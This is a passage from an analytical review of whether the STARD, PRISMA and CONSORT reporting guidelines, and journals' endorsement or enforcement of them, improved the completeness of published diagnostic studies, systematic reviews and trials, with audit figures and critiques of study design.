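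The specialist journals' Jadad scores stayed flat as the diagrams became more common. The scale is an imperfect measure of reporting, since a trial whose patients couldn't be blinded loses points even if its report is complete. Each figure in the table also rests on only 25 to 48 papers. Still, it looks as though authors could add a diagram without describing their methods any better.

*Effect of editors’ implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts* (Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues, 2012) did test for a break, though only in abstracts. It applied an interrupted time series to trials published from 2006 to 2009 in five leading general journals. An extension of CONSORT for abstracts came out in January 2008. Two of the journals did not mention it in their instructions to authors, the *BMJ* mentioned it but had no policy to implement it, and the other two had an active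 policy. According to the summary in EASE's *Editors’ implementation of CONSORT guidelines* (2013), reporting improved where editors actively implemented the guideline, and publishing it without such a policy was generally ineffective. The result may not carry over to full papers, because an editor can quickly fix an abstract of a few hundred words, but a detail missing from a full paper may be one the researchers never recorded.

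## Diagnostic accuracy studies before and after STARD

A diagnostic accuracy study compares a test with a reference standard. Its estimates of sensitivity and specificity depend on which patients the researchers recruited and how they handled missing or unreadable results. Suppose a scan finds 48 of 50 advanced cancers and 30 of 50 early ones. Its sensitivity would be 78% in a study of all 100 patients but 96% in a study of only the advanced cases. If another scan is positive in 80 of 100 people with the disease, negative in 10 and unreadable in 10, its sensitivity is 89% if the researchers exclude the unreadable scans, 80% if they count them as negative and 90% if they count them as positive.

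### Twelve journals from 2000 to 2012

The longest series on STARD covers the same 12 journals in three different years. Six are general, such as the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*, and six are specialist, such as *Radiology* and *Gut*. *The quality of diagnostic accuracy studies since the STARD statement* (Smidt, Rutjes and colleagues, 2006) scored 124 papers from 2000 and 141 from 2004 on the original 25-item list. *Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies: Some Improvements after 10 Years of STARD* (Korevaar, Wang and colleagues, 2015) used the same form on 112 papers from 2012. The mean number of items reported was 11.9 in 2000, 13.6 in 2004 and 15.3 in 2012.

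Completeness rose by 1.7 items in both intervals, but the first lasted four years and the second eight, so the yearly gain was about 0.43 items up to 2004 and 0.21 afterwards. STARD came out in January 2003, inside the first interval. If reporting was already improving by 0.21 items a year before then, that trend would explain half of the first gain, leaving about 0.85 items, or 3% of the list, for the launch. If it was already improving by 0.43 a year, the launch may have added nothing. With only one year of data from before STARD, the series can't show which trend held. The slowdown is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two gains (0.6 to 3.0 items and 0.9 to 2.5) are compatible with an equal yearly rate.

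The series is evidence against an effect that built up slowly. Seven of the 12 journals mentioned STARD in their instructions to authors in 2004. In 2012, 11 did, and eight of those required it. If authors had responded to those instructions, reporting should have improved faster after 2004, but it did not. Only 7 of the 112 papers from 2012 mentioned STARD.

Some of the first gain may also come from more generous scoring. In early 2005, while scoring the 2004 papers, Smidt's team rescored 32 of the papers from 2000 (Smidt, Rutjes and colleagues, 2006, *Reproducibility of the STARD checklist*). They scored 0.39 items higher the second time (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 1.2). That could be chance, but if the raters had become that much more generous, it would explain nearly a quarter of the 1.7-item gain.

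Ratings of single items shifted more. The raters judged that 9 of the 32 papers reported the severity of patients' disease the first time, and 15 the second. In the main audit, the share of papers reporting severity rose from 23% in 2000 to 53% in 2004, one of the largest gains on the list, but some of that rise probably came from a similar shift in the raters' judgments. The increase in flow diagrams, from 2% of papers in 2000 to 12% in 2004 and 36% in 2012, is hard to doubt, because the raters agreed both times that none of the 32 papers had one.

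Reporting of several items declined between 2004 and 2012. The share of papers that said how researchers sampled participants, for example whether they took consecutive patients, fell from 77% to 55%, about the same as in 2000. Fewer papers reported who read the test under study or how accuracy varied between subgroups. The share that reported how many eligible patients missed one of the tests, and why, was 61% in 2000, 59% in 2004 and 57% in 2012. Other items improved between 2004 and 2012. The share of papers giving confidence intervals for accuracy rose from 40% to 66%, and the share giving the time between the two tests rose from 25% to 53%. A member of the first team trained the 2012 raters, but none of them had scored the earlier papers, so small changes in either direction may reflect a different reading of an item.

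The gain was also uneven across papers. No paper from 2000 reported more than 20 items, but 10% of those from 2012 did. Korevaar, Wang and colleagues conclude that the worst quarter of papers hardly improved after 2004. That seems slightly too pessimistic, since the share reporting half the items or fewer fell from 38% to 26%. Still, most of the improvement was in papers that were already fairly complete.

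### Pooling the early audits

Korevaar, van Enst and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting quality of diagnostic accuracy studies*, collected 16 audits of 1,496 papers. Six audits gave separate results for papers published before and after STARD's launch, and pooling these showed a gain of 1.41 items (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 2.18). This doesn't independently confirm the 12-journal series, because Smidt's audit is one of the six and supplied 141 of the 383 post-launch papers. The pooled result also covers a short period. According to the full text, 349 of the 383 papers appeared in 2004 or 2005, so many of the studies would have begun before STARD existed.

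The six pooled audits may also be a favourable selection. Six others examined change over time but didn't give figures that the team could pool. Of these, one found an upward trend and four found no improvement.

STARD's developers were disappointed with the results. In *Reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, an article for the EQUATOR network, which runs a library of reporting guidelines, Korevaar and Cohen (2015) write that they had expected major improvements to follow automatically because so many journals were adopting STARD. The revised STARD came out later that year.

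### Why totals under the 2015 list do not line up

Researchers have since used the new list to audit papers in several fields. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy studies*, scored papers in the journal *European Radiology*, and they cite an audit of pathology papers by Hogan and Fraga (2020). Three other audits cover bedside ultrasound (*Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*), glaucoma (*Diagnostic accuracy research in glaucoma is still incompletely reported*) and depression screening (*Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies*).

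| Field or journal | Papers | Mean items reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside ultrasound | 74 | 19.7 of 30 | 66% |
| *European Radiology* | 114 | 15.9 of 29 | 55% |
| Glaucoma imaging | 106 | 16.8 of 31 | 54% |
| Pathology | 171 | 15.4 of 34 | 45% |
| Depression screening | 106 | 11.5 of 34 | 34% |

The scores are not good evidence that pathologists report less than radiologists, because their denominators differ. Hogan and Fraga counted each half of a two-part item as a full item. Stahl's team scored these papers as it did those in *Radiology*, giving half a point for each half and dropping one item.

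This difference in counting matters very little. Scoring the *European Radiology* papers with each half as a full item gives 18.3 of 33, still 55%. Restoring the dropped item would put the score between 54% and 57%, depending on how many papers reported it. The ten-point gap between the two fields must therefore come from the papers or from how strictly the raters read them, and the totals can't show which.

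Scores on single items suggest that much of the difference between audits comes from the raters. The ultrasound auditors found study objectives and hypotheses in all 74 of their papers, while Stahl's team found them in 15% of the papers in *European Radiology*. Stahl's team credited all 114 of its papers with a structured summary, while the depression auditors judged 85% of summaries only partly adequate. Such ratings partly explain the low depression total. On average, the depression papers reported 11.5 items adequately, 8.6 partially and 10.1 inadequately, and most of the remaining items were inapplicable. Giving half credit for partial items and leaving out the inapplicable ones would raise the score from 34% to about 52%.

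Scores for the same journal can be just as far apart. In 2012, 92 of the 112 papers in the 12-journal series had a table of the test's results against those of the reference standard. *Radiology* published 30 of the 112, so at least 10 of its papers had such a table, even if all 20 papers without one were also in *Radiology*. For 2015, Stahl and colleagues found one in only 2 of the journal's 39 papers. The two versions of the item are worded almost identically, so the wording doesn't explain the gap. It is much more likely that the two teams had different ideas of what counted than that *Radiology* nearly stopped printing these tables within three years.

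### A compulsory checklist in *Radiology*

The clearest evidence therefore comes from comparisons in which the same people scored both sets of papers. *Radiology* had endorsed STARD since 2003, long before it made checklists compulsory. In the audit of that change, described earlier, the median number of items reported rose from 18.0 in 2015 to 19.5 in 2019. The means calculated from the item counts were 17.7 and 19.9, and Stahl and colleagues estimate the gain at 2.2 items (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.3).

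*European Radiology* is a useful comparison because the same two reviewers scored its papers from the same two years by the same rules. Its editors began encouraging authors to follow STARD in mid-2017 but did not make the checklist compulsory. The mean rose from 15.1 items in 42 papers from 2015 to 16.3 in 72 papers from 2019. The extra gain in *Radiology* is therefore:

(19.9 − 17.7) − (16.3 − 15.1) = 1.0 item

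Combining the uncertainty in the two gains gives a rough 95% interval of −0.4 to 2.4 items for the difference between them, so the compulsory checklist may have added much more than encouragement did, or no more at all. More than half of the 2.2-item gain could have happened without the compulsory checklist, through the new STARD list of October 2015, which authors in both journals could use, or through a general improvement in imaging research.

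The comparison has other weaknesses. *European Radiology* changed its own policy during the period, so the comparison shows what a compulsory checklist added to encouragement. A journal that did nothing might have improved less. *Radiology* was also 2.6 items ahead before its rule began. Its authors and editors may already have cared more about reporting, and such journals may respond better to a rule.

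The two journals differ more clearly on particular items.

| Share of papers reporting | *Radiology* 2015 | *Radiology* 2019 | *European Radiology* 2015 | *European Radiology* 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram of participants | 38% | 96% | 21% | 50% |
| How participants were sampled | 56% | 93% | 45% | 54% |
| Baseline characteristics | 62% | 93% | 55% | 61% |
| Eligibility criteria | 82% | 85% | 62% | 58% |
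| Reference standard in replicable detail | 62% | 63% | 45% | 44% |
| Time between the two tests | 56% | 44% | 55% | 54% |
| How missing results were handled | 31% | 22% | 29% | 25% |
| How indeterminate results were handled | 28% | 22% | 17% | 6% |
| Sample size and its basis | 5% | 11% | 7% | 4% |

The first three items, together with study objectives and hypotheses, account for about two-thirds of *Radiology*'s gain. The share of studies with a flow diagram rose by 58 points in *Radiology* and by 29 in *European Radiology*. An editor can quickly see whether a manuscript has a flow diagram or a table of patients' characteristics, and authors can usually produce either from data they already have. This may be why a compulsory checklist worked best for these items.

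Reporting of missing and indeterminate results did not improve in either journal, though these results can change sensitivity as much as the unreadable scans did in the opening example. Across both journals, 18 of 81 papers from 2015 explained how the researchers handled indeterminate results, compared with 10 of 99 from 2019. Some of the other papers may have had no indeterminate results. The individual falls in *Radiology* also involve few papers, since one paper accounts for nearly four percentage points in the 2019 sample. Still, nothing here suggests that the checklist helped with these items.

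Missing explanations of sample size are the strongest sign that *Radiology*'s editors didn't insist on every item. Three years after the checklist became compulsory, 24 of 27 published papers did not say how the researchers had arrived at the number of participants. An editor who checked each manuscript against the checklist would have noticed the omission. The authors may have marked the item as not applicable, or given a page number for something else, but the journal still published the papers.

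The gain may also have depended on the kind of study. In *Radiology*, it was 3.3 items (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 5.0) for prospective studies, where researchers plan the data collection before doing the tests, and 1.4 (−0.1 to 2.9) for retrospective studies, which use existing records. The smaller gain would make sense if researchers using old records had less to add, but the two intervals overlap a good deal, and only 11 of the 2019 papers were prospective.

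## Systematic reviews before and after PRISMA and its 2020 revision

A systematic review draws its data from other people's studies, so to repeat the review, a reader has to find the same studies and take the same numbers from them. Readers need the exact query for each database, because a search for "back pain AND exercise" will miss a trial that uses the words "lumbago" and "physiotherapy" instead. They also need to know how many records the search returned, how many the reviewers excluded at each stage, and why. The risk-of-bias assessment shows which studies the reviewers doubted, and the data taken from each study let a reader recalculate the pooled result.

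Few reviews supply all of this. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* is part of REPRISE, a project to repeat published reviews. Its researchers started with 300 reviews from November 2020 and kept only those that gave the full query for every database, the number of records each search returned, the list of included studies, and each study's result in the first meta-analysis. Nguyen, Kanukula and colleagues (2022) had already scored the same 300 in *Changing patterns in reporting and sharing of review data in systematic reviews*. Only 81 (27%) gave the full query for every database, so that condition alone ruled out 219.

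### Reviews from 2004 and 2014

Reviews once explained their methods far less clearly. *Evaluations of the uptake and impact of the Preferred Reporting Items* (Page and Moher, 2017) cites an audit of 50 medical reviews from 1985 and 1986, only one of which clearly explained how it had found, selected and appraised the evidence. The QUOROM guideline followed in 1999, and PRISMA replaced it in 2009.

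Page, Shamseer and colleagues (2016) made the main comparison across those years in *Epidemiology and Reporting Characteristics of Systematic Reviews of Biomedical Research*. They randomly selected 300 of the 682 systematic reviews they found that were added to the MEDLINE database in February 2014, and compared them with 300 that an earlier team had collected from November 2004. One person scored each 2014 review, and a second person rescored 30 of them. The two disagreed at least once on 42 of the 88 questions, so one author rechecked those questions in every review.

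Page and colleagues concluded that only a few items had improved substantially and that others, including the full search query and the funding source, had barely changed. But the November 2004 sample included 125 Cochrane reviews, which are unusually complete, because Cochrane published quarterly that year. The 2014 sample included only 45, which lowered the later averages.

The 2004 rates for each type of review can be reweighted to the 2014 mix. For a full query in at least one database, the 2004 rates were 78% for Cochrane reviews, 18% for other treatment reviews, 11% for epidemiology, 17% for diagnosis and prognosis, and 28% for the rest:

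(78% × 45 + 18% × 119 + 11% × 74 + 17% × 33 + 28% × 29) ÷ 300 = 26%

The same calculation for other items gives the last column below.

| Share of reviews reporting | 2004 | 2014 | 2004, with the 2014 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram of study selection | 7% | 69% | 8% |
| Reasons for all exclusions at full text | 48% | 70% | 42% |
| Formal assessment of the studies' quality | 67% | 70% | 47% |
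| Full query for at least one database | 42% | 45% | 26% |
| Funding source | 59% | 64% | 49% |
| A primary outcome | 51% | 47% | 37% |
| Start and end dates of every search | 69% | 65% | 63% |

With the mix of review types held constant, reporting of the full search query rose by about 19 percentage points rather than three, and it rose in all five types. Only the reporting of search dates stayed flat. Outside Cochrane, reporting of protocols didn't improve either, with 14% of reviews mentioning one in 2004 and 13% in 2014.

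Page and colleagues also used a stricter definition of a systematic review, which favours 2014 because it excluded 87 articles that the 2004 team would have counted. Even if none of the 87 had a flow diagram, adding them would lower the 2014 figure only from 69% to 61%, which would still be a very large gain over 2004.

The rise in flow diagrams also overstates how much readers gained, because part of it came from authors moving counts from the text or a table into a diagram. The share of reviews giving complete selection counts in the text or a table fell from 35% in 2004 to 7% in 2014. Counting every format, the share with complete counts rose from 42% to 75%, about half the rise in diagrams. QUOROM already had such a diagram, but five years after its publication almost nobody used it. Journals' growing support for PRISMA is a likely cause of the change after 2004, though two samples can't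 rule out a background trend.

### Cochrane reviews and the rest

Within the 2014 sample, reporting differed most between Cochrane reviews and the others. Among treatment reviews, 98% of the 45 from Cochrane gave a full search query for at least one database, compared with 34% of the 119 others. Similarly, 96% of Cochrane reviews and 55% of the others reported their funding source, and 98% and 56% reported who extracted the data and how. But only 51% of Cochrane reviews included a flow diagram, compared with 79% of the others.

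Cochrane authors write in software that prompts them for the required information, and editors hold them to Cochrane's own reporting standards. Page and colleagues suggest that this process and the word limits at other journals explain the difference. The process is probably a large part of the explanation, but people willing to publish a protocol and complete a long Cochrane review might have written fuller reports anywhere.

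### Reviews that cite PRISMA and reviews that do not

Page and colleagues also compared the 42 treatment reviews outside Cochrane whose authors said they had used PRISMA with the other 77. Nearly all of the 26 items examined were more common in the reviews that used PRISMA, but the differences were smaller than those between Cochrane and other reviews, and fewer were statistically significant.

Authors decide whether to cite PRISMA, which makes this comparison hard to interpret. Those who cite it probably have some training in review methods, work with a librarian who does, or are submitting to a journal that asks for the checklist. Any of these could make a paper more complete even if the author never opened PRISMA. Page and colleagues did not adjust for such differences, and 42 reviews would have been too few to adjust for many of them. The comparison also misses authors who followed the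 checklist without mentioning it.

Nguyen and colleagues compared 294 reviews of health interventions from 2020 with 110 similar ones from the 2014 sample. The share citing a reporting guideline rose from 29% to 82%. The share giving a full search query for at least one database rose from 55% to 72%, the share giving the total number of records found from 83% to 100%, and the share explaining how data were prepared for analysis from 15% to 34%. Most other items were already near 100% or changed too little to be sure the difference was real.

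The 2020 reviews that cited a guideline were not clearly more complete on any item than those that cited none. The advantage seen in 2014 may have come from the kind of author who cited PRISMA early, and disappeared once nearly everyone cited it. But the comparison was weak because only 55 reviews cited no guideline. A percentage based on 55 papers can be off by 13 points either way, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit of five or ten points.

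Panic, Leoncini and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of the Endorsement of the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews*, distinguished an author's choice to mention PRISMA from a journal's choice to adopt it. Nine of 70 gastroenterology journals mentioned PRISMA in their instructions to authors. From those nine, the team took 15 reviews from 2012 that mentioned PRISMA, 15 from 2012 that did not, and 30 from the year before each journal adopted it. They added 30 reviews from 2012 in ten leading journals that had never adopted it.

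| Reviews | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Adopting journals, 2012, PRISMA mentioned | 90.1% |
| Adopting journals, 2012, PRISMA not mentioned | 91.1% |
| Adopting journals, the year before adoption | 83.1% |
| Journals that never adopted PRISMA, 2012 | 85.3% |

Whether a review mentioned PRISMA made no difference, but the journal seemed to matter. Panic and colleagues conclude that endorsement improved reporting, but they scored the other ten journals only in 2012. If those journals had also been at 78% a few years earlier, the whole gain could be background trend. The gain was also uneven. After adoption, 29 of 30 reviews reported the study selection properly, up from 19 of 30, while 14 of 30 gave the full search strategy, against 15 of 30 before.

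Page and Moher found no controlled study planned in advance to test whether PRISMA works, and they remark that nobody would bring a drug to market on that basis. They found 100 studies that evaluated PRISMA or its extensions, all observational. Fifty-seven had scored reviews against the checklist, 6,487 reviews in all, but most pooled reviews from before and after 2009, so Page and Moher could not compare the two periods. Among the 2,382 reviews known to date from 2010 or later, nine of the 27 items were each reported by fewer than two-thirds of reviews. Only 21% reported whether a protocol or registration existed.

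### Audits since the 2020 revision

The revised PRISMA, published in March 2021, has items on full searches for every database, the certainty of the evidence (how confident the reviewers are in each pooled result), and whether data and analysis code are publicly available. The 300 reviews Nguyen examined came out a few months earlier and provide a baseline for searches and data sharing.

*Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist* (Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues, 2024) sampled non-Cochrane reviews of treatments published between January 2022 and February 2023. Of 222 reviews that cited PRISMA in some form, only 67 named the 2020 version. On average, those 67 reported 42.6% of the items, and none reported them all. The study had no comparison group. The raters gave credit only when a review contained every essential element of an item, and they usually counted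 inapplicable items as failures, so part of the low score comes from the method.

In *Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review*, Suda, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) compared all 31 reviews that used PRISMA 2020 in emergency medicine journals from 2021 to 2023 with 100 that did not, 78 of which used the 2009 version. Two people scored each review. *Reporting quality of systematic reviews published from 2011 to 2024* scored 20 reviews from one Korean nursing journal and had no comparison group.

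| Audit | Reviews | Full search, every database | Methods for judging certainty | Availability of data and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivaldi and colleagues | 67 using PRISMA 2020 | 12% | 7% | – |
| Suda and colleagues | 31 using PRISMA 2020 | 52% | 48% | 52% |
| Suda and colleagues | 100 not using it | 51% | 35% | 40% |
| *Reporting quality of systematic reviews* | 20 in one journal | 100% | 0% | – |

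The search column ranges from 12% to 100% for supposedly the same item, and Nguyen's baseline was 27%. This spread probably comes more from how strictly raters scored the item than from differences between fields, so these audits can't show whether the reporting of searches has improved since 2021. In the one comparison where the same team scored both groups, reviews that used PRISMA 2020 reported their searches no better than reviews that didn't.

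Suda and colleagues found overall completeness of 72.8% with PRISMA 2020 and 68.4% without, but their conclusion that using the new version significantly improved reporting is too strong. Their significance test treated 1,270 item scores from 31 reviews as independent, although careful authors tend to report more items than careless ones. The groups also differed in ways that predate any use of the checklist. First authors in China wrote 32 of the 100 comparison reviews but 4 of the 31 that used PRISMA 2020, and the reviews that used it had more often registered a protocol (61% against 45%).

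Only one of the 41 items, the method for judging whether missing results had biased the review, was clearly more common with PRISMA 2020 (77% against 53%). Descriptions of changes to the protocol were clearly less common (61% against 93%), apparently because the team excluded inapplicable papers from the count only in the comparison group. Across 41 items, chance alone would produce about two differences this large on average. Reporting of certainty and data availability was 13 and 12 points higher with PRISMA 2020, but with so few reviews, chance could easily produce gaps of that size.

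Authors can satisfy the item on data and code without sharing anything, because PRISMA only requires them to report what is publicly available. In Nguyen and colleagues' sample from 2020, 93 of the 300 reviews had a statement about data or code, but only 20 shared any material and two shared their analysis code. Such statements could become more common after 2021 without more reviews sharing material.

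Sharing was more common in journals that required shared data or a statement about it (16 of 87 reviews) than in other journals (4 of 213). Eight of the 20 reviews that shared material came from journals specialising in systematic reviews, such as Cochrane's. When the specialist journals are removed from the group with a requirement, about 11% of the remaining reviews in that group shared something, against 2% in journals without a requirement. Journals with such a rule may attract authors who were already willing to share, so the rule may explain only part of the difference.

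### Why so many reviews cite PRISMA

Systematic reviews cite a reporting guideline far more often than other studies do. Only a minority of trial reports mention CONSORT, and a smaller share of diagnostic studies mention STARD, but 82% of reviews from 2020 cited a guideline, usually a version of PRISMA. Journals encouraged this by endorsing PRISMA. More than 175 journals and publishers had done so by August 2016, according to *Reproducibility of Search Strategies Is Poor in Systematic Reviews*. PRISMA's flow diagram also helps, since authors who copy it have an obvious reason to cite its source.

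Authors also seem to cite PRISMA as evidence that they did the review properly. In the 2014 sample, 87 reviews mentioned a reporting guideline, and 45 of those described it as a guide to conducting the review, which is not its purpose. Some reviewers even use reporting guidelines to grade the quality of the studies they include. *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews* found that the misunderstanding persisted among 200 reviews from 2021 to 2024 that cited the new version. Only 20.5% clearly described using it to guide reporting, while 55.5% described its use wrongly, typically as a method for doing the review. The remaining 24% used ambiguous wording, such as having "followed" PRISMA.

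An author can misdescribe PRISMA and still report every item, so these figures don't measure completeness. But they suggest that authors often cite PRISMA as a procedure for searching and screening, and such authors may see a flow diagram as sufficient proof that they followed it. *The case of the disappearing librarians* fits this pattern. All 209 reviews it examined had a PRISMA-style flow diagram, but only 78% had a repeatable search, and 9% gave no search strategy.

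Of the 300 reviews in the 2020 sample, 174 cited neither a protocol nor a registration record, although the 2009 checklist has an item on this. Only 55 reviews cited no reporting guideline, so at least 119 of the 245 that cited one, nearly half, still left this information out. Reviews can also be relatively complete without mentioning a guideline. Of the 45 Cochrane reviews in the 2014 sample, the most complete group that Page and colleagues examined, only one mentioned a guideline.

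## Journals that endorse or enforce a guideline compared with those that do not

Researchers have studied whether journals endorse reporting guidelines far more often than whether journals enforce them, partly because researchers can look up a journal's instructions to authors online but rarely know what its editors do with a manuscript.

### Two ways to compare journals

Some audits compare endorsing journals with others over the same years, but the endorsers' papers may already have been more complete before endorsement. Others compare papers in the same journal before and after it endorsed the guideline, so any difference may partly reflect the background trend or other changes the journal made at the time, such as to its word limits.

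Both designs need the date of endorsement, which journals seldom publish. In *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) looked for each journal's endorsement in the CONSORT Group's list of endorsers, then in the journal's instructions to authors and editorials. If they found none, they assumed the journal had never endorsed CONSORT. They asked editors of endorsing journals for dates, except in audits that covered many journals, where this took too much work. Without a date, a 2003 paper in a journal that endorsed CONSORT in 2006 can be wrongly counted in the endorsing group.

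Papers already in press cause a similar problem, because a paper published a month after endorsement has usually passed peer review under the old instructions. Turner and colleagues therefore counted a journal as an endorser only after six months. Papers counted in the wrong group usually make the two groups look more alike, which hides part of any real effect. The existing advantage of better journals exaggerates the effect, and raters who know which journal a paper comes from can exaggerate it too.

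### The Cochrane review of CONSORT

Turner and colleagues collected 50 audits of 16,604 trial reports. They looked at 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 CONSORT checklist, four questions about who was blinded, and a total score. For each outcome, they divided the share of trials reporting it in endorsing journals by the share in other journals, so a risk ratio above 1 favours the endorsers. They used 99% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95% because they doubted the quality of many audits.

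| Item | Audits | Trials | Risk ratio (99% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 16 | 2,396 | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) |
| How the sample size was chosen | 11 | 1,843 | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) |
| Sequence generation | 14 | 2,231 | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) |
| Scientific background | 5 | 513 | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) |
| Details of the treatments | 6 | 638 | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) |
| Eligibility criteria | 6 | 683 | 0.95 (0.56 to 1.62) |

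Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 outcomes. Only five of these differences were statistically significant: the first four in the table and the total score. The result for scientific background disappeared when the team left out audits that did not strictly fit its definition of endorsement.

The 27 outcomes come from the same papers, so a group of generally better papers would lead on nearly all of them. Some outcomes also overlap, since the total score combines the individual items. Leading on 25 of 27 is therefore weaker evidence of a difference than it would be if the outcomes were independent. The 25 results are closer to one finding measured many times, and that finding doesn't show why the papers were better.

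In endorsing journals, 45% of trials reported allocation concealment adequately, compared with 22% in the others. The risk ratio is below 45 ÷ 22 because the team calculated a ratio within each audit and then averaged the ratios. Even in endorsing journals, more than half of the trials did not adequately report this item, which CONSORT had asked for since 1996. About three-quarters of the variation between the audits' results for this item was beyond what chance would produce, so the size of the difference depends heavily on which journals an auditor chooses.

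None of the audits was an experiment, and only four of the 53 publications describing them reported any adjustment for other differences between the groups. If, for example, the endorsing journals rose from 35% before they endorsed CONSORT to 45% afterwards, while the other journals rose from 17% to 22% over the same years, the final gap between the groups would be 23 points. But the endorsing journals would probably have gained five points anyway, so endorsement would have added only five. Turner and colleagues found some data on how endorsing journals reported trials before they endorsed, and on how other journals changed over time, but judged the data too sparse to pool.

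The before-and-after comparison within endorsing journals had even less data. Eleven audits contributed, and 15 of the 27 outcomes had results from fewer than five of them.

Turner and colleagues conclude in the abstract that endorsement "may beneficially influence" completeness, which is fair, but they drop the "may" in the summary for general readers. A shorter version of the review, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (2012), declares that three of its five authors form the CONSORT Group's executive and a fourth is on the group's research staff.

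### Why the review of other guidelines reached a different verdict

Stevens, Shamseer and colleagues (2014), in *Relation of completeness of reporting of health research to journals' endorsement*, asked the same question about 101 guidelines other than CONSORT. They screened 15,249 records and found 26 audits, covering only nine guidelines, that allowed a comparison by endorsement. They could analyse 13 audits of seven guidelines, including STARD, PRISMA and STROBE. For almost every item, reporting did not differ significantly between endorsing and other journals. They concluded that there was insufficient evidence to say whether endorsement is related to completeness.

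Shamseer, Turner, Altman, Schulz and Moher worked on both reviews, and both used 99% confidence intervals. The reviews differed mainly in how much data they had. In the second, the typical comparison between endorsing and other journals included 85 papers, and the typical before-and-after comparison included 20.

Eighty-five papers would have been too few to detect even the largest effect in the CONSORT review. Suppose 43 papers come from endorsing journals and 42 from others, and each group reports an item at the rate the review found for allocation concealment. Then 19 papers in the first group and 9 in the second would report it. The risk ratio would be 2.1, with a 99% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 5.0, so Stevens and colleagues would have recorded no significant difference.

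Two of the reviewers' methods also made it harder to detect an effect of endorsement. When they didn't know when a journal had endorsed a guideline, they used the guideline's publication date, so some papers from before endorsement counted as coming after it. They also excluded nine audits whose raters had split or reworded every item. Splitting items, as the TRIPOD team advised, makes ratings more reliable, but reviewers can't easily pool the results unless auditors also publish a score for each original item.

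PRISMA was one exception, as endorsing journals had a significantly higher total score. Nikola Panic, who led the comparison of gastroenterology journals described earlier, supplied raw data to the review, so this result may partly repeat his findings.

"Insufficient evidence" here means that there were too few papers, not that endorsement failed. The CONSORT review included enough papers to show that endorsing journals report trials more completely, but its evidence on whether endorsement caused this has the same weaknesses as the evidence on other guidelines.

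Both teams also had to group very different policies together. A journal counted as an endorser whether it "encouraged" authors to consult CONSORT or required a completed checklist. If a quarter of endorsing journals enforced the guideline and gained 40 points, and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be only 10 points. Enforcement seems rare. Stevens and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which only 19 of 116 journals mentioned reporting guidelines in their instructions to peer reviewers, and none explained how to use them.

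### Written policies and declared use in 20 journals

Cisneros-Barrios, Hernández-Delgado and colleagues (2026) tried to separate strict journal policies from weak ones in *EQUATOR reporting guideline use and editorial enforcement in four medical specialties*. They searched 794 research articles that five ophthalmology journals published in 2024 for the names of 18 reporting guidelines. One team member judged that a guideline was suitable for 672 of the articles. In total, 192 articles named a guideline, equal to 28.6% of the 672. Earlier work by members of the team, on papers from 2019, found rates of 10.2% in orthopaedics, 7.2% in rheumatology and 6.3% in infectious diseases.

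The ophthalmology figure depends heavily on one journal. In *JAMA Ophthalmology*, 84 articles named a guideline, but the team considered one suitable for only 70, which gives a rate of 120%. The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts articles that named a guideline when the team thought none was needed. Without that journal, the ophthalmology rate is 108 out of 602, or 18%.

The team also read the instructions to authors of all 20 journals and graded them from 1 (no mention of guidelines) to 6 (a compulsory checklist, verification and consequences). No journal was at level 1. The table groups the published rates by level.

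| Policy level | Journals | Median rate of declared use | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: refers to general guidance only | 6 | 7% | 3% to 18% |
| 3: suggests using guidelines | 1 | 12% | – |
| 4: strongly recommends them | 3 | 8% | 6% to 25% |
| 5: requires them | 7 | 10% | 4% to 15% |
| 6: compulsory checklist with verification | 3 | 17% | 7% to 120% |

Cisneros-Barrios and colleagues measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often, in each pair of journals, the one with the stricter policy also has the higher rate. Tau is 1 if this is true of every pair, −1 if it is true of none, and 0 if there is no pattern. They found a tau of 0.24, which was not significant.

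That result is weak evidence against enforcement, for three reasons. With 20 journals, tau would have to reach roughly 0.32 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship. The team read the policies in October 2025, but 15 of the 20 journals supplied papers from 2019. A journal that introduced a compulsory checklist in 2022 would count as strict, even though its 2019 papers predate the rule. The grades are also based on journals' written instructions, which may differ from what their editors did.

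Declared use of a guideline is also a problematic outcome measure. Authors who complete a checklist but never name the guideline in the paper are counted as non-users, and a paper that declares use may still be incomplete.

Two studies of animal research suggest that a sentence in a journal's instructions can lead authors to name a guideline without reporting much more. *Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)* compared 41 articles from two anaesthesia journals that endorsed guidelines for animal research with 241 from two that did not. In the endorsing journals, 59% of articles named a guideline, compared with 0.8% in the others, but most individual items showed no significant difference. Articles in the endorsing journals more often gave the total number of animals but less often gave the method of random assignment. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, which covered papers on animal welfare,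 pain relief and anaesthesia, found no significant difference in fully reported items in 2015 between journals that supported the ARRIVE guidelines and those that did not.

### Editors who ask for the missing items

The interrupted time series on trial abstracts by Hopewell and colleagues gives a clearer view of enforcement, because the editors described what they did. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The Lancet* emailed authors at the revision stage asking them to make the abstract follow the CONSORT extension for abstracts, or assistant editors changed the text themselves. The other three journals, the *BMJ*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had no such policy.

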